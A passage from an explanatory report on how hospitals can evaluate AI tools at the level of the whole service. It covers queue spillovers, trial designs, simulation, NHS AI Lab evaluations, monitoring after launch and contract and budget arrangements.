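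Al-Ajlouni and Njei reply that local priorities differ, that rigid thresholds would be inappropriate, and that the alternative is unstructured judgement. They are right that a common list is better than leaving each hospital to rely on the seller's figures. But they also want people to be able to compare tools using the index, which is difficult if every hospital chooses its own weights. And without a threshold, a hospital could keep a tool whatever its score.

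They suggest that the results could eventually influence payment and contract renewals. That would give developers a reason to improve their products, but also to raise their scores in ways that don't help the service. Nobody has yet tested the index on a real tool. In the meantime, a hospital could use the five domains as a checklist, report each result separately and add a main outcome for patients. None of this requires agreeing on weights.

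## How to test whether the whole service has improved

To find out whether a hospital's results improved because of a tool, the hospital has to estimate what they would have been without the tool. The usual way is to compare people who had the tool with people who didn't. This comparison can mislead when both groups depend on the same scanner, clinic or budget.

Suppose 200 patients would each wait 20 days for a CT scan. An AI tool flags 100 of them, and the hospital scans them five days earlier. The hospital has no extra scan slots, so the other 100 wait five days longer.

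| | Wait without the tool | Wait with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged patients | 20 days | 15 days |
| 100 other patients | 20 days | 25 days |
| Average of all 200 | 20 days | 20 days |

With the tool, flagged patients wait ten days less than the others, so a comparison of the two groups shows a ten-day gain. But the flagged patients gained only five days, and the average wait has not changed. Choosing the 100 patients at random would make the groups alike at the start, but the comparison would still overstate the gain because the tool would make the unflagged patients wait longer.

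A *spillover* is an effect on people who do not use the tool. Ordinary randomised trials are designed on the assumption that there are none. Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If a tool prevented unnecessary scans, the queue would get shorter for everyone, and the trial would show no difference between patients with and without the tool. LungIMPACT, which randomised by day, had this weakness.

The hospital could avoid the ten-day error by averaging the waits of all 200 patients. But that average could change because a radiographer left or more patients came in winter, so the hospital still needs a comparison with places that don't have the tool. The average also doesn't show which patients moved forward. If the flagged patients are the ones with cancer, the new order may be well worth having, so the evaluation should measure their wait separately.

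### Job-search help in France

Job seekers also compete for a limited number of vacancies. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested intensive help for young French graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. Private agencies gave each graduate an adviser, who was supposed to meet them every week and look for suitable vacancies.

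The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). Within each area, they then chose at random who got the offer. They could compare people with and without an offer in the same area, as in an ordinary trial. They could also compare people without an offer in areas that had the programme with people in areas that didn't, which shows how the programme affected those who weren't offered help.

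After eight months, people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same area who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas without the programme. So only about 0.4 points of the gap was a gain, and the rest was a loss for other job seekers. After 12 months the gap had disappeared, according to a summary by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to.

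The help may still have worked well for the people who used it. Only 35% of those with an offer enrolled. If the other 65% lost 2.1 points, as people without an offer did, those who enrolled must have gained about 5 points (0.35 × 5 − 0.65 × 2.1 ≈ 0.4). They found work sooner, but largely by taking jobs that others would have had.

These estimates are imprecise, although the study included nearly 30,000 people. Taken literally, they imply that in an area where half of the job seekers had an offer, the programme lowered the share with a stable job by about 0.9 percentage points ((0.4 − 2.1) / 2 ≈ −0.9). A net effect close to zero is more plausible, and Crépon and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost. They had no data on less educated job seekers, who may also have lost out.

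Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive job markets, people in programme areas who were not offered a place were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have stable work than people in areas without the programme. Crépon and colleagues also cite studies of a British youth scheme and an online job market that found little displacement. In their model, displacement depends on how much the number of jobs grows when people search harder. Similarly, a hospital that opened its scanner on Saturdays when the queue grew would not have to delay one patient to help another.

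### Randomising hospitals, start dates and shares

A *cluster-randomised trial* randomly assigns whole hospitals or offices to use the tool or go without it. In the scanning example, the average wait would be 20 days in both groups of hospitals, so the trial would correctly find no gain. Each cluster has to contain the whole queue, so if three hospitals send patients to one scanning centre, the researchers need to put all three in the same cluster.

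The design needs more patients because those at the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The number needed is roughly

n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of patients needed in a trial that randomises individuals, m is the number of patients at each hospital, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. If n is 2,000, m is 200 and ρ is 0.02, the trial needs about 10,000 patients in 50 hospitals. With 2,000 patients per hospital, it would need about 82,000 patients and still 41 hospitals. Collecting more records at each hospital therefore helps very little, and researchers have to recruit more hospitals instead. Trials that randomise individuals are much cheaper, but when patients share a queue, their results are biased, and a larger trial makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

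In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every hospital gets the tool, but start dates are assigned at random. For example, 40 hospitals could spend three months without it, after which ten more would start every three months. All 40 would have it after a year, and the trial would end three months later. Because each hospital can be compared with itself before and after it gets the tool, the design can need fewer hospitals than one with fixed groups if the hospitals differ a lot from each other. Managers may also accept it more readily because every hospital eventually gets the tool.

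The main drawback is that the roll-out takes a year longer than switching the tool on everywhere at once. The comparison ends when the last hospitals start using the tool, so the trial can't measure a slow outcome such as deaths. It could also miss a queue that takes a year to build up, because the last ten hospitals use the tool for only three months. The analysis has to compare hospitals within the same month. Otherwise, if waits were falling everywhere, the tool would appear to have shortened them, because more hospitals have it in the later months.

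Staggering start dates doesn't prevent spillovers if people who share a queue start at different times. The Wisconsin trial of AI scribes, for instance, staggered start dates by clinician rather than by clinic, so it could have missed effects on the clinicians' colleagues.

The French study used a *saturation design*, which varies the share of people treated in each area. A health authority could do the same with the skin-lesion tool by giving it to none, half or all of the family doctors who refer patients to each clinic. If the tool overloads clinics, patients whose doctors don't have it will wait longer in areas where half of the doctors do than in areas where none do. This is useful to know before a national roll-out, because a tool that does no harm in a small pilot may overload clinics when every doctor has it.

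Saturation designs need many areas because they divide them into several groups. The French study ran from 2007 to 2010 and divided 235 areas among five shares, an average of 47 areas each. Its results still did not show whether displacement grew as the share rose, perhaps because the study was too small. Few health services could find 235 separate clinics and scanners for a trial. Using only three shares would leave more areas in each group but would show less about how the effect changes with scale.

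### Simulating patient flow before buying a tool

A hospital can look for an overloaded step before it buys anything by running a *discrete-event simulation*, a program that moves imaginary patients through the service one event at a time. Each patient queues for a free scanner or doctor, then goes on to the next step or home. Running the simulation many times with different random arrivals shows how long the waits would usually be and how often they would become very long.

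The program needs the date of each referral, the length of appointments, opening hours, staff rotas, missed appointments and the rules for who goes first. It also needs the share of patients who go from each step to the next. Someone then has to estimate how the tool would change one of these figures, such as the share of X-rays that lead to a scan. That estimate often comes from a study in another hospital and may be the weakest input, so it makes sense to try a range of values.

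The simulation should first reproduce the hospital's existing waits, preferably for months whose data its builders did not use to set it up. As a simple check, the average number of people waiting should equal the number who join each day multiplied by their average wait in days. If 20 people join a day and wait ten days on average, the list should contain about 200. If it contains 300, the data are wrong or the list includes people who no longer need a scan.

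Suppose a hospital takes 300 chest X-rays a day, 6% of them lead to a CT scan, and the hospital can scan 20 people a day. That makes 18 referrals a day, which is within capacity. If a tool raised that share to 7%, there would be 21 referrals a day, and the queue would grow by one person a day. After 60 working days it would be 60 people longer, which adds three days to the wait.

After launch, the hospital can check each part of this prediction. If the share is 7% but the queue has grown by 120 people instead of 60, the hospital must be scanning only 19 people a day, perhaps because of cancelled appointments. If it checked only the final wait, it would learn that the prediction was wrong but not why.

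Simulations are less reliable when people change their behaviour. If shorter waits encourage family doctors to refer more patients, a simulation that keeps referrals constant will underestimate waiting times. Simulations also can't show whether an earlier scan makes anyone healthier. They are therefore better for ruling out a tool that would overload the next step than for proving that a tool is worth buying.

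### British guidance and the NHS AI Lab

The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to start planning before a tool is introduced. They should write down how they expect the tool to produce its benefits, what could go wrong, and how good the evidence is for each assumption. The guidance suggests a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the project has failed and think of plausible reasons. Evaluators should also collect baseline results from before the tool's introduction. They should consider an experiment before any other design, check whether effects differ between groups, and evaluate again after the full roll-out.

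The guidance points out that software makes experiments easier, because evaluators can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. It lets evaluators choose whether to randomise individuals or sites, but a footnote says that randomising individuals reduces the sample needed. It does, but it also produces a false ten-day gain when patients share a scanner.

One of the guidance's invented examples shows how an evaluation can miss harm even when it is designed to detect it. Officials use AI to spot fraudulent grant applications. Two groups each assess about 20,000 applications. The group using the tool rejects 10%, and the group without it rejects 5%. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections on appeal in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the tool did not cause more legitimate applications to fail. But because the group using the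 tool rejected twice as many applications, about twice as many of its rejections were overturned.

If the tool doubles the number of rejections and applicants still overturn 4% of them, successful appeals rise from 40 to 80. The number of successful appeals per 1,000 applications would be a better balancing measure than the share of rejections overturned, because it would double from two to four.

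The NHS AI Lab, a £143.5 million programme that ran from 2019 to 2024, often lacked the baseline data that the guidance now asks for. Cresswell and Taylor, in *Maximising the impact of artificial intelligence in health and care*, write that this limited what their independent evaluation could conclude about the programme's effects and return on investment. One project, a diagnostic tool that cost £1.25 million, saved an estimated £44 million across 150,000 patients.

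That result is probably not typical. The economic analysis concentrated on mature tools whose benefits could be "estimated with confidence", according to NHS Arden & GEM CSU's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab*. This was a sensible way to get reliable figures, but the figures don't show what the other tools achieved.

Some of the largest benefits may have gone unmeasured. Cresswell and Taylor found that projects had more potential when they changed how a service worked than when they automated a task, but many ended too soon to show it. Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise* reports that, according to the evaluation, many projects also focused on popular areas such as diagnosis and did not always address wider needs such as planning resources.

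Cresswell and Williams (2026), in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, compare the AI Lab with two earlier NHS computer programmes. The people running these programmes were under pressure to show quick results, and often measured what went into a project instead of what came out. One policymaker interviewed about the AI Lab complained that people "genuinely just want to measure something".

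The lab's most advanced projects had independent evaluators from an early stage, but only two of the 13 planned a randomised trial, both randomised by site, according to NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations*. The others compared results before and after the tool was introduced, and some also made comparisons with a similar site that did not have it. The evaluators joined after companies had made their deployment plans, which sometimes limited the choice of sites or made it hard to randomise. An interim report on a stroke tool left it unclear whether the tool or a national trend explained a rise in operations to remove clots.

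NHS England still favours such designs for future programmes because they let developers update the software during the study. It advises allowing at least two years to evaluate a tool at several sites, including several months each for planning the study, collecting baseline data and letting staff get used to the tool. Even a well-planned study may not go ahead as designed. One team planned to compare four hospitals that used a chest-imaging tool with four that did not, but recruited only two to use it. Clinicians at those two were not using its output to treat patients, so the team studied old records instead.

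### Monitoring after launch

The results of an evaluation may not last, because patients, staff and software all change. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews what happens to an AI tool's output once it reaches a clinic. It cites studies in which doctors accepted fewer alerts as repeated alerts increased. Endoscopists have also become less responsive to repeated prompts from polyp-detection software.

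A hospital should record what staff do after each alert, because a tool's accuracy score does not show whether staff act on the alerts. Suppose a tool correctly warns of 50 patients a month who need urgent treatment. If staff act on 80% of the warnings at first and 40% a year later, the number of patients it helps falls from 40 to 20 a month, although the tool is as accurate as before.

Work can also shift without anyone planning it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe alert systems that showed doctors fewer alerts but moved work to other people. The hospital needs to count those people's hours too.

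*Model drift* is a change in a model's performance over time, for example because patients or medical records have changed. One model was used across the US Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the armed forces. Over time, a smaller share of its warnings proved correct and false alarms increased. In another study, updating a model that predicts kidney injury improved its performance, but an update can also introduce faults. Nearly 45% of the radiology AI devices in one American analysis had received software updates, so a hospital needs to record which version it was using when a problem appeared.

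The share of a model's warnings that prove correct can fall because staff acted on them, even if the model has not got worse. If the model warns that 100 patients are likely to be admitted to hospital, and nurses keep 30 of them well at home, those 30 warnings will look like false alarms. Before replacing the model, the hospital should therefore check whether patients with warnings got extra care.

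Harmful advice from a tool also shows only that patients might come to harm. In 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. The clinics had good reason to correct the advice, but counting bad recommendations would not have shown how patients fared.

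Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals model an AI tool's effect on tests, referrals and workload before launch, then monitor those figures along with waiting times and patient outcomes. Each figure should have someone responsible for it and a level that triggers action, such as changing the alert threshold, adding appointments or returning to the old system. They leave the levels to each hospital, and nobody has yet tested whether this plan prevents harm.

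### Contracts and budgets

A hospital can pay a supplier for results instead of for the software, but the contract has to define what counts as a result. In the French programme, agencies received 25% of the maximum fee when someone enrolled, 40% when that person found a job lasting more than six months, and 35% if they were still employed six months later. The maximum fee was up to €2,100, so as much as €1,575 depended on the person getting and keeping a job. But the government paid the same amount even when the job would otherwise have gone to another job seeker.

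*Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* proposes paying American family practices for mental health care when a clinician reviews an AI warning and takes a documented action, or when a patient completes a referral for a social problem. It also proposes bonuses and withheld payments to encourage equal treatment of different groups. Paying for completed referrals is better than paying for alerts, but clinics would still earn more by acting on doubtful warnings, and the extra referrals could lengthen the wait for people who need help most.

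A payment based on the whole service would avoid some of these problems. For example, a hospital could pay the supplier a bonus if its average wait for a cancer diagnosis fell relative to similar hospitals without the tool. The supplier would gain nothing by moving one patient ahead of another. But it would lose money if a scanner broke down, and would probably charge more to cover that risk. It might also sell only to hospitals with spare capacity, where improvement is easiest.

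Budgets are another obstacle when one department pays for a tool and another benefits. Cresswell and Williams describe a similar problem with shared data systems, where the NHS as a whole would gain but each organisation may be unwilling to pay. Suppose an AI tool costs a radiology department £100,000 a year and saves the hospital's wards £150,000. Radiology would refuse to buy it. But if the wards paid radiology £120,000 a year, radiology would gain £20,000 and the wards £30,000.

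This works only if the wards spend less. If the £150,000 is the estimated value of empty beds, and new patients fill those beds, the wards will pay for the same staff as before and also owe radiology £120,000. The extra patients may be a good reason to buy the tool, but the money should then come from the hospital's central budget. Ercole's model of hidden beds supports this, because in it wards cooperate when the hospital covers the extra work.

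Departments may also disagree about how much they would have spent without the tool. A ward that has to hand over its savings has a reason to claim that its costs would have fallen anyway, while radiology has a reason to credit the tool for the savings. They can limit the argument by agreeing on the baseline and the method of calculation before the tool is introduced.

The contract should give the hospital access to the data it needs for monitoring, notice of software updates, and the right to pause the tool if waits exceed an agreed limit. A supplier may ask for a higher price for the right to pause, or try to set the limit so high that the hospital could never use that right. So the hospital should use its own waiting times to choose the limit before negotiating.
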